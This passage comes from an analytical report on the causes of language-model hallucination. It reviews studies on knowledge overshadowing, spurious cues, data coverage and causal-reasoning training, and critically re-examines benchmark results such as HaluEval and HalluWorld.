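| Where an event happened | 51.2% | 59.4% | 67.8% | 74.4% |
| A person's gender | 57.8% | 60.3% | 63.2% | 68.2% |
| Questions containing "not" | 72.7% | 76.8% | 81.5% | 83.0% |

In *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025), the group turned this into a formula. They trained models from scratch on sequences of randomly chosen tokens and found that the hallucination rate R follows

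R = α log(P / P₀)

P is the ratio of popular to rare statements, and α and P₀ are constants fitted to the data. Formulas of the same form hold for the number of parameters in the model and for relative length, which is the number of tokens in the shared wording and the distinguishing detail together, divided by the number in the detail alone. In "A famous singer in North Korea is", the detail "singer" is one token in seven, and a model that overlooks it answers "Kim Jong Un".

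A logarithmic law means that each doubling adds the same number of percentage points. The formulas fitted to the random sequences predicted hallucination rates in models fine-tuned on ordinary language with an average error of 8.0% of the actual rate. In the 2024 figures, each doubling adds roughly six to eight points for questions about place, which is consistent with the law, but for questions about time the increase grows from about four points to 12. The law must also stop holding at some point, since Llama-2 had already reached a hallucination rate of 100% on random sequences at a ratio of 100:1.

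The effect of size is the weakest of the three in the earlier data. Across the Pythia models, the average rate on random sequences was 77.3% at 160 million parameters and 82.1% at 2.8 billion, with almost no change in between. Larger models usually memorise more, but here they did not make fewer errors.

Zhang and colleagues explain the effect as excessive generalisation, in which the model compresses similar statements into one pattern and loses the detail that distinguishes them. In the 2024 experiments, stronger weight decay, a standard way to make networks generalise better, also raised the hallucination rate. The smoothing learner in kernel regression likewise generalises better but loses detail.

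The random sequences have no causal mechanism to learn, so a model's errors on them cannot come from learning correlations instead of causes. The model gives the popular answer after the shared tokens even when a later token makes the rare one correct, a mistake it would not make if it had fully learned the correlations.

A method called CoDA can also recover some of the missing information from the finished model, without further training. It hides one part of the question at a time to find the overlooked detail, then lowers the score of answers the model would have given without that detail. On questions where a familiar proverb conflicts with the instructions, CoDA raised Llama-2's share of correct answers from 28.8% to 41.9%. The model still failed most of these questions, so the result does not show that all the errors come from unused knowledge.

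Newer models make similar errors. In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) wrote descriptions that each fitted two scientists, then added a fact that ruled one out. They put 2,925 such questions to models from the GPT, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek families, without web search. When the models had only the two names to choose from, they answered between 2.5% and 37.2% of questions wrongly, depending on the model and its reasoning setting. Many errors occurred even though the model answered separate questions about the relevant facts correctly, so more coverage of those facts in the training data would probably not have helped.

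Hu and colleagues also derive a theorem in which the more frequent association determines the model's answer. The theorem adds little to the experiment because it assumes that the rest of the prompt doesn't change the relative plausibility of the two candidates, which is close to assuming that the model ignores the deciding fact.

One of their examples does involve a mechanism. When a user wants to go to a car wash 50 metres away and asks whether to walk or drive, many models recommend walking because the distance is short. Causal reasoning gives the right answer, which is to drive, because the car has to be there to be washed, while the common association between short distances and walking gives the wrong one. In the surname experiment, both give the same answer.

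### Sentence patterns as false cues

The wording of a question can also act as a cue. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OLMo-2 models with 1, 7 and 13 billion parameters on 21,606 facts about places, people, organisations and creative works. They gave each type of fact its own sentence pattern, a fixed order of nouns, verbs and other parts of speech. They deliberately kept the wording neutral. For example, to teach the models which country a place belongs to, they wrote only that the place "is generally understood to have a fundamental association with" the country.

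The 13-billion-parameter model named the right partner 94% of the time with the familiar pattern, but 40% of the time when the researchers put the same pair into a pattern that belonged to another type of fact. Accuracy fell by 41 and 51 percentage points in the smaller models, so larger size did not clearly help.

However, many of the answers counted as wrong are not false. One model completed a sentence linking Catalonia "with its corresponding" by writing "province", where the researchers expected "Spain". The pattern came from facts about what kind of thing something is. The wording was neutral, so the pattern was the main sign of which type of fact should complete the sentence, and a sensible learner would use it. The drop shows that models learn such cues, but it is poor evidence that the cues make them state falsehoods.

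In a more worrying result from the same study, all three models still named the original partner at least 90% of the time when the researchers replaced key words with their opposites but kept the familiar pattern. If the changed sentence denies a real link, completing it with the true partner makes it false. Shaib and colleagues also found drops between patterns in GPT-4o, but they call this result speculative because they do not know whether GPT-4o's training data contained the patterns.

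Wang, Dong and colleagues tested a cue unrelated to the people being asked about. During refusal training, they often used one fixed wording for questions about unknown people's professions, while the wording of questions about known people varied freely. As this link grew stronger, the models answered fewer questions about known people correctly and declined fewer questions about unknown people. A likely reason is that they learned to refuse a wording instead of recognising an unfamiliar person. Unlike a surname, the wording of a question is no evidence of whether the model has the answer, so this is a much clearer case of harm from a spurious correlation. However, the models failed to learn about the limits of their own knowledge, not about causes in the world.

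Researchers can sometimes trace such a habit to particular training examples. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) reports that one model used the phrase "I hope it is correct" in answers to two-part mathematics questions. The model never used the phrase when its fine-tuning data didn't contain it, and how often it did so changed with the number of examples that contained or lacked the phrase. The phrase is harmless, but the experiment is good evidence that fine-tuning data cause habits of wording.

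### Sparse data as a rival explanation

Hansen and Wang (2026), in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, argue instead that models hallucinate where they have seen too little data. They studied a 350-million-parameter video model that predicts the next frame of a simulated game or robot task from the previous frames and the player's action. They trained it on 200 tasks from a 427-hour collection in which every action is labelled. They could run the simulators to compare the predicted video with what would really have happened.

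They found three kinds of failure:

- The model misperceives the scene before predicting anything. Given an unfamiliar maze, it may redraw the player and the goal correctly but add the walls of a maze from its training data.
- The model ignores the action. To test for this, the researchers shuffled the actions between examples and measured how much the prediction error grew. If it grew by less than 10%, they counted the actions as ignored.
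- The predicted scene departs from what is physically possible. In the game Pong, for instance, the ball may reappear in play after a point.

The second failure is causal in Pearl's sense, because the model predicts what usually comes next instead of what follows from this action. Hansen and Wang attribute all three failures to the same gaps in the data.

The first remedy changed only how often the model saw each task. The 20 tasks with the most video made up 26% of all frames, and the 20 with the least made up 0.7%. Giving every task equal weight during further training improved the predicted video by 0.88 decibels, or about 18% less squared error per pixel. The model also became more sensitive to actions.

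The second remedy added data. On ten tasks that were missing from the training set, the model's predictions were far worse than simply repeating the last frame. The researchers collected 50 recordings of each task in different ways and continued training. They then let the model plan actions and scored the results from 0 to 1:

| Added recordings | Video compared with repeating the last frame | Effect of shuffling actions on error | Planning score |
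|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.5 dB worse | × 1.29 | 0.276 |
| No actions taken | 0.7 dB better | × 1.55 | 0.163 |
| Random actions | 2.7 dB better | × 2.00 | 0.228 |
| Actions chosen where the model seemed likely to err | 3.0 dB better | × 2.00 | 0.325 |
| Expert program | 2.8 dB better | × 2.04 | 0.362 |
| People playing freely | 3.9 dB better | × 2.42 | 0.362 |
| All of these together | 4.0 dB better | × 2.34 | 0.390 |

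Changing the data reduced the errors, which is strong evidence that coverage matters. The kind of data matters too. In the table, recordings in which nobody acted made the predicted video far more accurate but the planning worse. The planning scores come from only three attempts per task, so small differences mean little, but a model can clearly get better at prediction without becoming more useful for choosing actions. The coverage and causal explanations overlap here, because recordings with varied actions are interventional data, and using them to fill the gaps also taught the model what its actions do.

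Hansen and Wang call hallucination in these models "inherently a data coverage issue", but the number of frames per task poorly predicted which tasks went wrong. It scored 0.60 at identifying tasks where the model ignored actions and 0.53 for impossible scenes, where 0.5 is chance. Signs of uncertainty inside the model scored between 0.87 and 0.94. A task can have hours of video and still leave some situations uncovered, so the number of frames is a poor measure of coverage. But if coverage is defined by the model's uncertainty, the explanation becomes hard to refute. The study is also limited to simulated tasks with rules that fix what happens next, so it provides little evidence about arbitrary facts.

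In text, a simple measure of coverage was also a weak predictor of hallucination by itself. *Measuring the Impact of Lexical Training Data Coverage on Hallucination Detection* (2025) counted how often short word sequences occurred in 1.3 trillion tokens of training text. The counts added some information to the model's own probabilities, but they missed paraphrases, so a fact that the training text stated in other words would have looked uncovered.

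### What each explanation predicts

The two explanations make different predictions about false answers:

| | Misleading correlation | Sparse coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Where errors concentrate | Where a strong pattern points away from the truth | Where the training data contain few similar cases |
| What the false answer says | What the pattern suggests | Nothing in particular |
| The model's confidence | High | Low, or different on each attempt |
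| Effect of weakening the pattern without adding cases | Fewer confident errors | None |
| Effect of adding cases while keeping the pattern | Small | Fewer errors |

The surname experiment favours the correlation explanation on the fourth row. Every known person had 50 descriptions and every unknown person had none at every value of ρ, so coverage cannot explain why refusals fell as ρ rose. The video experiment favours the coverage explanation on the last row. The overshadowing experiments are harder to assign to either explanation, because a ratio of 100:1 could come from adding popular statements, which strengthens the pattern, or from removing rare ones, which reduces coverage.

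The results on confidence seem to conflict. Uncertainty revealed most failures in the video model but few of the unfounded answers about people with telling surnames. Kernel regression offers a possible explanation, since a learner facing a gap in its data is uncertain if the surrounding cases disagree and confident if they agree. On this account, a model has to guess where its training data has gaps, and correlations in the data determine what it guesses and how sure it is. The maze with the wrong walls fits both parts of this account, because its layout was missing from the training data and the false walls came from a layout that was included.

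## Experiments that teach or prompt causal reasoning

Researchers can also teach a language model causal reasoning explicitly and check whether it then hallucinates less. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Causal Reasoning*, Li, Shen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on 25,368 examples. Each example contains a question, a causal graph, a reasoning trace that works through the graph, and an answer.

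After this training, the best model answered 95.33% of questions correctly on CLadder, a test of causal reasoning on which people score 94.8%. The abstract also reports a 10% improvement on HaluEval, a hallucination benchmark, and the paper concludes that better causal reasoning reduces hallucination. No other study comes as close to testing that link directly. But HaluEval does not measure how often a model makes false statements itself, and the study lacks the comparisons needed to show whether the causal content of the training caused the improvement.

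### A husband, a wife and an alarm clock

CLadder consists of yes-or-no questions about invented situations, covering all three of Pearl's levels. Li, Shen and colleagues give an example in which a husband's decision to set the alarm affects whether his wife sets it, and both decisions affect whether it rings. She sets it 74% of the time when he doesn't and 24% of the time when he does. The question also states how often the alarm rings in each case:

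| | Wife doesn't set it | Wife sets it |
|---|---|---|
| Husband doesn't set it | 8% | 54% |
| Husband sets it | 41% | 86% |

The model has to say whether the husband has a positive effect on the alarm, leaving aside his effect through his wife. The training example lists the three variables and then the arrows, from husband to wife, husband to alarm and wife to alarm. It keeps the wife's behaviour as it would be if he did not set the alarm, and averages his effect over her two choices:

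0.26 × (0.41 − 0.08) + 0.74 × (0.86 − 0.54) ≈ 0.32

When he sets the alarm, he directly raises the chance that it rings by 32 percentage points, so the answer is "yes". The alarm is only 10 points more likely to ring on days when he sets it than on days when he doesn't, because she sets it less often when he does. But that difference is also positive, so a model that ignored the graph and just compared the days would also have answered "yes".

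DeepSeek-R1 wrote the graphs and explanations from CLadder's formal solutions. Li, Shen and colleagues kept only the outputs whose final answer matched CLadder's, which is a weak check on the reasoning when only two answers are possible. This left about 6,350 examples, and they used each one four times, changing only the order of the variables and arrows. The questions state which variable affects which, so the model copies the graph rather than discovering it.

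### Three ways to get an answer

Li, Shen and colleagues compared their method with five ways of prompting the original models, such as asking for step-by-step reasoning. They also trained the models on the same questions and answers without the graphs and reasoning. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, using the best prompting method for each test:

| Model | CLadder: prompting | CLadder: answers only | CLadder: full training | HaluEval: prompting | HaluEval: answers only | HaluEval: full training |
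|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 72.9 | 87.3 | 95.3 | 51.7 | 45.0 | 54.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 74.3 | 74.9 | 92.4 | 48.3 | 43.7 | 48.5 |
| Baichuan2-7B | 52.3 | 69.6 | 72.5 | 47.0 | 42.1 | 50.4 |
| Mistral-7B | 59.6 | 67.6 | 92.8 | 46.9 | 49.1 | 51.7 |

On CLadder, the full training performed best with every model, but better graphs explain only part of the gain. GPT-4o-mini graded the DeepSeek model's graphs at 8.97 out of 10 before training and 9.17 after, while the model's accuracy rose 18 points. The model probably improved mostly at calculating from a graph it could already draw.

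### What the HaluEval score measures

For *HaluEval*, Li, Cheng and colleagues (2023) had ChatGPT write false but plausible versions of correct answers, dialogue replies and news summaries. The test shows a model either the correct text or the false one and asks whether it contains a hallucination. A model could get better at judging someone else's text in this way and still make as many false statements of its own. The test also gives no credit for abstaining.

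The items also don't focus on facts determined by causal structure, where causal knowledge would be most likely to help. One question asks for the political party of the man who opened the Royal Spa Centre in 1972. The correct answer is Conservative and the false one is Labour, and a model could not work out which is right from any causal graph. When judging a summary, a model mainly has to compare it carefully with the article.

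The results by task fit this. Each entry shows the percentage of correct verdicts with the best prompting method for that task, then with the full training:

| Model | Dialogue | Question answering | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 56.4 → 60.8 | 43.4 → 44.8 | 58.0 → 59.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 53.4 → 48.6 | 43.8 → 44.4 | 51.8 → 52.6 |
| Baichuan2-7B | 47.8 → 50.6 | 48.4 → 49.6 | 48.0 → 51.0 |
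| Mistral-7B | 47.6 → 53.4 | 47.8 → 48.2 | 46.8 → 53.6 |

In question answering, the task that depends most on arbitrary facts, no model gained more than 1.4 points and all four stayed below 50%.

The paper does not explain how the 10% was calculated. Llama's overall score is 3.2 percentage points higher than with the best prompting method, 10.0 points higher than with answer-only training and 11.5 points higher than with the worst prompting method. The last figure appears to be the "up to 11%" in the paper's conclusion, so the 10% is probably in percentage points too. In relative terms, the gain over the best prompting method is 6% for Llama and 10% for Mistral.

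All these scores are close to the 50% expected from random guessing. Over 1,500 verdicts, random guessing would usually score between 47.5% and 52.5%, so only Llama's 54.9% is clearly better than chance.

Some scores are lower than random guessing would produce. With one prompting method, the DeepSeek model was right only 35.7% of the time. It may have given verdicts that the researchers could not count, or consistently favoured some feature of the false texts. That feature could be length, since *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) reports consistent length patterns across HaluEval's tasks. Training that fixed either problem would raise the score without teaching the model anything about causes.

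### The missing comparisons

Training on the graphs and reasoning together raised HaluEval scores by between 2.6 and 10 points over answer-only training. Compared with the best prompting method, answer-only training raised Llama's CLadder score by 14 points but lowered its HaluEval score by almost 7. A model can get much better at a causal test while getting worse at recognising hallucinations, which doesn't fit well with a link between causal errors and hallucination.

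Defenders of the error link could reply that answer-only training teaches shortcuts instead of causal reasoning. *CausalFlip* (2026) supports this reply. It found that models can answer causal questions from patterns of wording, and that training on intermediate steps helps. But if models can score 87% on CLadder by using shortcuts, a high score there is weaker evidence of causal reasoning.

The two kinds of training used the same number of examples, but a full example contains several hundred words of structured explanation, while an answer-only example ends with little more than "yes" or "no". Li, Shen and colleagues did not train any model on equally long, structured reasoning without causal content, so the benefit may have come from learning to work through a problem before answering rather than from the causal content. Li, Cheng and colleagues had already found that adding reasoning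 steps can help models recognise hallucinations.

The AAAI version of the paper compares the fully trained Llama with a Llama model that DeepSeek had trained on general reasoning. On HaluEval, the fully trained Llama scored 54.9% and the DeepSeek model scored 43.6%. But the two models' training differed in content, quantity and length, and the DeepSeek model scored 48.3% with a different prompt.

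The researchers also did not train a model on wrong graphs, for instance by attaching the alarm-clock graph to a question about crop prices. If wrong graphs helped as much as right ones, causal knowledge could not explain the HaluEval gain. Other experiments suggest this is possible. *Beyond Semantics* (2025) trained models to find routes through mazes and swapped the reasoning traces between problems. These models did at least as well as models trained on correct traces, and far better than models trained on solutions alone. In *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations* (2025), corrupting 70% of the digits in the training examples lowered average accuracy by only 4.3 points.

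The models whose graphs improved most also gained most on HaluEval over the best prompting method, which favours the causal explanation. Mistral ranked first on both measures, followed by Baichuan, Llama and the DeepSeek model. With four models, the two orders would match by chance once in 24 times. However, the pattern disappears when we compare the full training with answer-only training, because Mistral gained least in that comparison. The DeepSeek model had also already learned to reason at length, so it might gain little from any further training in structured reasoning, causal or not.

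A correct answer also doesn't show that the model used the graph it wrote. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) checked the written reasoning behind answers to school-level mathematics problems. The reasoning was invalid for 0.5% of correct answers at a depth of 15 operations and for 31.6% at a depth of 23.

### A null result and other work from 2026

No replication of the HaluEval result seems to have been published. In *The Abstraction Gap in Vision-Language Causal Reasoning*, Hoang and Hasan (2026) took models that answer questions about pictures and fine-tuned them on 45,000 examples with short causal chains, such as one leading from a strong wind to toppled beach umbrellas. The training did not change how often the models hallucinated on tests of whether their answers match the objects in a picture.

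This is only weak evidence against the error link. The models that were bad at writing causal chains improved little, so they may not have learned much about causes. Causal reasoning also rarely shows whether a particular object is in a picture.

In *Causal Scaffolding for Physical Reasoning*, Tang, Ma and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned similar models to reason in line with causal graphs that experts drew. The models then answered questions about physical scenes more accurately, but this does not show whether they made fewer false statements about other things. Similarly, *Can Post-Training Transform LLMs into Causal Reasoners?* (2026) compares five ways of training models on artificial SCMs, but tests them on causal inference.

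*Generating Effective CoT Traces for Mitigating Causal Hallucination* (2026) measures a kind of hallucination, using pairs of events that are or are not causally related. Because this is a test of causal judgement, an improvement on it cannot show that better causal reasoning reduces other false statements.

### Causal chains in the prompt

*CIP* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) adds causal information to the prompt and leaves the language model unchanged. A separate model with 7 billion parameters extracts relations between people, things and events from a long document. The language model then receives the question, these relations and the document.

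With the extracted relations, GPT-4o's answers to 800 questions contained an average of 2.96 claims that matched the source material, compared with 0.35 without them. The abstract presents the difference of 2.6 as a gain in the "Attributable Rate", but it is a count of supported claims per answer, which can rise because the answers get longer. The prompts may have contributed to longer answers, because only the ordinary one includes an instruction to be concise. To know whether hallucination fell, we would also need the number of unsupported claims, which the paper does not give.

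A second measure, the causal consistency score, checks only whether the causal claims in an answer form a circle, so a false claim like "umbrellas cause rain" would pass. GPT-4o's score rose from 0.05 to 0.40. Taken literally, the lower score means that 95% of its ordinary answers contained circular causal claims, which is hard to believe.

The extracted relations also include plain facts, such as who starred in a film, so an ordinary summary of the same length might have worked as well. Ma and colleagues did not test one. They also offer a proof that their method cannot increase the risk of hallucination, but the proof assumes that the extracted relations keep every relevant fact and leave out everything misleading. The main practical question is whether a real extractor can do that.

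### Detecting hallucinations from attention

Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *CausalGaze*, try to detect hallucinations instead of preventing them. They turn a model's internal state into a graph, with tokens as points and attention weights as links, and train a detector to classify answers as factual or hallucinated. To find the links that matter, they compute a sensitivity for each one:

Sᵢⱼ = |Aᵢⱼ × ∂L/∂Aᵢⱼ|

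Here Aᵢⱼ is the attention weight between two tokens, and ∂L/∂Aᵢⱼ is the rate at which the detector's loss L changes with that weight. A small network uses these rates to strengthen or weaken links between tokens before the detector produces its output.

Kong and colleagues call this a counterfactual intervention, but they change the detector's input and not the language model. The sensitivities show which links the detector relies on. To show that a link caused a false answer, they would have to change that link inside the language model and see whether the answer changed. The paper also does not explain what replaces the correct label, which is needed to compute the loss but is unknown for a new answer.

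The gains varied between models. The researchers report the probability that the detector ranks a random hallucinated answer above a random factual one. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, this probability rose from 0.839 with an earlier detector to 0.868 for Qwen2-7B, but only from 0.8803 to 0.8805 for Llama-2-7B. A detector reduces false statements only if someone uses it to withhold or correct the answers it flags.

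### Three meanings of "causal"

This literature uses "causal" for three different things:

- Causes in the world, such as rain making a street wet.
- Causal chains in writing, such as "rain → wet street" in a prompt or in a model's reasoning.
- Causes inside the network or its reasoning process, such as an attention link that changes the answer.

Written reasoning can be causal in form and affect a model's answer, but still be false. Suppose a prompt about the caretaker's street contains the chain "umbrellas → wet street", and the model therefore predicts a wet street after the council's giveaway. The prediction follows from the chain, but umbrellas don't make the street wet. Written reasoning may also have little effect on the answer that follows it. *Correlation or Causation* (2025) tested versions of Mistral-7B and found that fine-tuning mainly strengthened the direct link from the instruction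 to the answer.

None of these experiments tests causal structure that a model has learned from predicting ordinary text. Li, Shen and colleagues train with next-token prediction, but their training text describes the graphs explicitly, as do the CLadder questions. Ma and colleagues give the model the relations just before it answers. Kong and colleagues analyse how a network processes an answer, without testing what it knows about causes in the world. These results are compatible with models having learned either a great deal or almost nothing about causes from ordinary text.

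## What current language models get wrong

Comparing finished models is another way to look for the error link. If causal knowledge prevents false statements in general, models that make fewer mistakes about causes should also make fewer false statements of other kinds. *HalluWorld* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed data for this comparison. It applies the reference-world definition of hallucination to settings in which a program can check every answer.

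### Three settings and five types of question

- Gridworlds are small rooms divided into squares, with doors, keys, balls, fires and floods. There are 33 levels and 839 questions. The model reads a list of objects, a map drawn in text characters, or both together with earlier observations.
- The chess positions come from puzzles on the website Lichess. The researchers add 14 random legal moves to each, so that remembering known games does not help. There are 350 questions.
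- The terminal setting uses records of GPT-4o-mini attempting 110 software tasks. The researchers chose an old, weak model because its attempts are messier. GPT-5.4 wrote the 529 questions and rated their difficulty, which may favour models from the same company.

Each question belongs to one of five types:

| Type | Sample question | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Perceptual | Gridworld: how many blue balls can you see? | 14 |
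| Memory | Chess, from a list of moves without a board: how many black pieces have been captured? | 6 |
| Causal | Terminal: if the agent had deleted the faulty line from the other file, what would have happened to the error? | It would have disappeared |
| Uncertainty | Terminal: did the saved model learn anything from the training file? | The record contradicts this |
| Compound | Chess, from a list of moves without a board: name one legal move | Any of five moves |

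Uncertainty questions are meant to test whether a model recognises the limits of its evidence. Some of those in the sample have a definite answer, so they do not measure abstention alone. Chess has no such questions because the position is always fully known.

### Results in the gridworlds

The table gives the percentage of wrong answers:

| Model | Overall | Causal | Perceptual | Memory | Uncertainty | Compound |
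|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, thinking | 5.0 | 25.3 | 0.4 | 5.9 | 0.1 | 2.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5.9 | 20.1 | 3.7 | 3.8 | 3.4 | 4.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, thinking | 6.4 | 25.2 | 1.7 | 3.8 | 3.4 | 4.7 |
| o3 | 6.8 | 26.0 | 0.3 | 5.5 | 0.3 | 5.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.2 | 19.7 | 2.8 | 5.0 | 1.1 | 7.6 |
| o4-mini | 7.4 | 30.6 | 0.8 | 4.5 | 0.9 | 5.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, thinking | 7.7 | 24.0 | 1.1 | 6.2 | 1.1 | 7.5 |
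| o3-mini | 8.1 | 23.8 | 0.4 | 4.9 | 5.9 | 7.6 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 9.3 | 47.4 | 5.4 | 6.2 | 1.9 | 8.8 |
| GPT-4o | 12.6 | 29.0 | 10.0 | 17.2 | 0.5 | 11.3 |
| GLM-5 | 14.3 | 26.4 | 19.8 | 15.8 | 0.0 | 13.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 15.4 | 32.2 | 23.5 | 14.3 | 4.6 | 12.7 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 21.5 | 22.2 | 19.8 | 26.6 | 5.7 | 24.0 |
| Qwen-3-30B | 23.3 | 31.6 | 22.4 | 27.7 | 13.2 | 23.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 28.1 | 30.9 | 34.9 | 39.0 | 5.1 | 28.7 |

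Causal questions were the hardest type for 13 of the 15 entries. This is hard to see in the overall error rate because causal questions account for at most about a sixth of the answers. Kimi K2.6, for instance, erred on 9.3% of all questions but on 47.4% of the causal ones.

Apart from Kimi's, the error rates on causal questions all lie between 19.7% and 32.2%, while those on perceptual questions range from 0.3% to 34.9%. The best models almost never misread what they are shown, but they do little better than weak models on the causal questions. GPT-5.5 did slightly worse on these than GPT-5.4-mini.

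Extended thinking raised the causal error rate of Claude Opus 4.6 from 20.1% to 25.2%. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the rate rose from 19.7% to 27.1% at the highest setting. Liu and colleagues suggest that longer reasoning gives a model more opportunity to invent intermediate states. But GPT-5.5's rate stayed between 24.5% and 25.9% at every setting, including no reasoning, so longer reasoning doesn't raise the rate in every model.

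### Wrong mechanisms and false notice-boards

Some of the harder causal levels contain a notice-board that contradicts what the model has observed. A wrong answer on those levels may come from wrongly relying on the board rather than from poor causal reasoning. Readers can partly check this using the published results for individual levels.

Two levels have the same layout but different rules. In one, a gate that opens stays open. In the other, it locks again when whatever opened it is taken away. Each comes with and without a notice-board that states the rule correctly. A further level has permanent gates and a board that falsely claims they lock again. The table gives the percentage of wrong answers on each:

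| Model | Stays open, no board | Stays open, true board | Stays open, false board | Locks again, no board | Locks again, true board |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, thinking | 36.3 | 37.5 | 25.0 | 17.5 | 17.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 28.4 | 42.0 | 35.0 | 11.3 | 20.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.0 | 35.7 | 45.0 | 7.1 | 11.4 |
| GPT-4o | 56.2 | 50.0 | 37.5 | 8.8 | 12.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 61.3 | 61.3 | 48.8 | 11.3 | 11.3 |

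These models all made many more errors when the gates stayed open, as we would expect if they assumed that gates lock again. Telling them the true rule did little to correct this. Such errors are causal in the strict sense, because the model applies the wrong function to the gate.

Misplaced trust in false boards can't be the main explanation for most models. Of the 15 entries, nine made fewer errors with the false board than with the true one, five made more and one made the same number. GPT-5.5 got 25.0% of questions wrong on both levels with false boards, almost exactly its causal average, so leaving those levels out would hardly change its result. Trust may matter more for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which got 56.1% of questions wrong on a level that combines a flood, a fire and a false board.

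The format is another confound, because every causal level combined the list, the map and earlier observations. GPT-5.5 also erred on 22.9% of questions in a memory level that used this format, so long descriptions may account for part of the difficulty. Kimi's result is also doubtful. On the level where gates lock again and there is no board, it got every question wrong, including simple ones about which objects were present. A failure that complete may come from how Kimi formatted its answers or from the 256-token limit on them.

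Liu and colleagues also asked questions during a walk through each world, presenting every move and its result as a turn in a conversation. GPT-5.5 erred on 27.4% of these questions, compared with 40.7% when it saw the same states without the conversation. Its causal errors fell by 15.8 percentage points. GPT-5.4-mini had chosen all the moves, so GPT-5.5 benefited from reading a record of actions and their results without acting itself.

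### Results in chess and terminals

The same models performed very differently in the other two settings. The table again gives the percentage of wrong answers:

| Model | Chess, overall | Chess, causal | Terminal, overall | Terminal, causal | Terminal, uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, thinking | 0.3 | 1.0 | 5.9 | 0.9 | 23.1 |
| o3 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 10.2 | 4.7 | 23.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, thinking | 24.7 | 48.0 | 15.7 | 10.4 | 39.4 |
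| Claude Sonnet 4.6, thinking | 19.8 | 44.0 | 17.8 | 9.4 | 36.5 |
| GPT-4o | 62.9 | 53.0 | 38.4 | 35.9 | 47.1 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 44.5 | 34.0 | 56.5 | 56.6 | 73.1 |

GPT-5.5 erred on 48.3% of the chess questions without reasoning and 0.3% with it. Its knowledge of the rules was presumably the same in both cases, so nearly all of the errors without reasoning came from not working through the position. In the gridworlds, reasoning made almost no difference to its causal errors. A likely explanation is that reasoning helps a model derive consequences from a mechanism it has learned correctly, as in chess, but can't correct a mechanism it has learned wrongly, such as when it predicts that a gate will lock and the gate doesn't.

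Contradictory text also caused errors in chess. One condition added a line of code describing the position with two pieces swapped, although the correct board was still visible. GPT-5.5's causal error rate rose from 1.0% to 9.0%.

In terminals, the best models rarely failed on causal questions but often did on uncertainty questions. GPT-5.5's error rate was 23.1% on uncertainty questions and below 3% on every other type, so most of its false claims were about what the evidence could support.

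### Do causal errors go with other errors?

Because wrong causal answers count as hallucinations here, a fair test of the error link is whether models with fewer causal errors also make fewer errors of other types. The correlations below are this report's own calculations from the published tables. A rank correlation is 1 if two measures put the models in the same order, −1 if the orders are opposite, and about 0 if they are unrelated. With n entries and no ties, it is

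ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where d is the difference between a model's two ranks. For causal and overall errors in the gridworlds, Σd² is 276 and n is 15, so ρ is 0.51. But the overall rate includes the causal answers, so the other types are more informative:

| Causal errors compared with | Gridworlds (15 entries) | Chess (18 entries) | Terminals (13 entries) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptual errors | 0.43 | 0.75 | 0.91 |
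| Memory errors | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.88 |
| Uncertainty errors | 0.02 | none asked | 0.92 |
| Compound errors | 0.40 | 0.62 | 0.95 |

In the gridworlds, the link between causal errors and other errors is weak. With 15 entries, a correlation must exceed about 0.52 to pass the usual significance test, and none of the four does. Perceptual, memory and compound errors correlate with one another at 0.73 to 0.86, so causal errors seem partly separate from the rest. But this result is fragile, since leaving out GPT-5.4-mini alone raises the correlations between causal errors and those three types to between 0.55 and 0.63.

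The high correlations in terminals may have a simpler cause, which is that Liu and colleagues allowed the thinking models about 16,000 tokens and the others only 256. Each of the six thinking models made fewer causal errors than any of the seven others, and the same is true of perceptual, memory and compound errors. This split between the groups would produce a correlation of about 0.75 even if the order within each group were random.

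The causal scores also don't seem to measure a single ability. For the 14 entries with matching versions in both settings, causal errors in gridworlds and chess have a correlation of about −0.2. The Claude models did comparatively well with gridworld gates and floods and badly with chess moves, while o3 and o4-mini did the reverse. A model may know one domain's mechanisms but not another's, so a lower causal error rate in one setting is little reason to expect fewer false statements elsewhere.

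### False facts and abstention in late 2026

These worlds supply the model with most of what it needs. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025) instead tests factual recall in more than 40 topics, where the answer is often an arbitrary fact. When the testing company launched it, all but three models were more likely to give a false answer than a correct one. The current version, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, defines the hallucination rate as

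incorrect / (incorrect + partly correct + not attempted)

This is the share of false answers among the questions a model did not get right. It measures how often a model answers when it should have declined, not how often it says something false overall. Dividing by all questions gives a different picture:

| Model | Correct | Hallucination rate | False answers, share of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
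| GPT-5.5 | 57% | about 86% | about 37% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 65.4% | 63.6% | about 22% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 67.2% | 72.6% | about 24% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | about 57% | about 12% |

The approximate figures follow from the published accuracy and either the hallucination rate or the net score, which is the percentage correct minus the percentage incorrect. The GPT-5.5 row uses results that Artificial Analysis published earlier in 2026. The Fable 5.2 figures come from the October version of the test, which dropped questions that had become too easy, so the rows are not strictly comparable.

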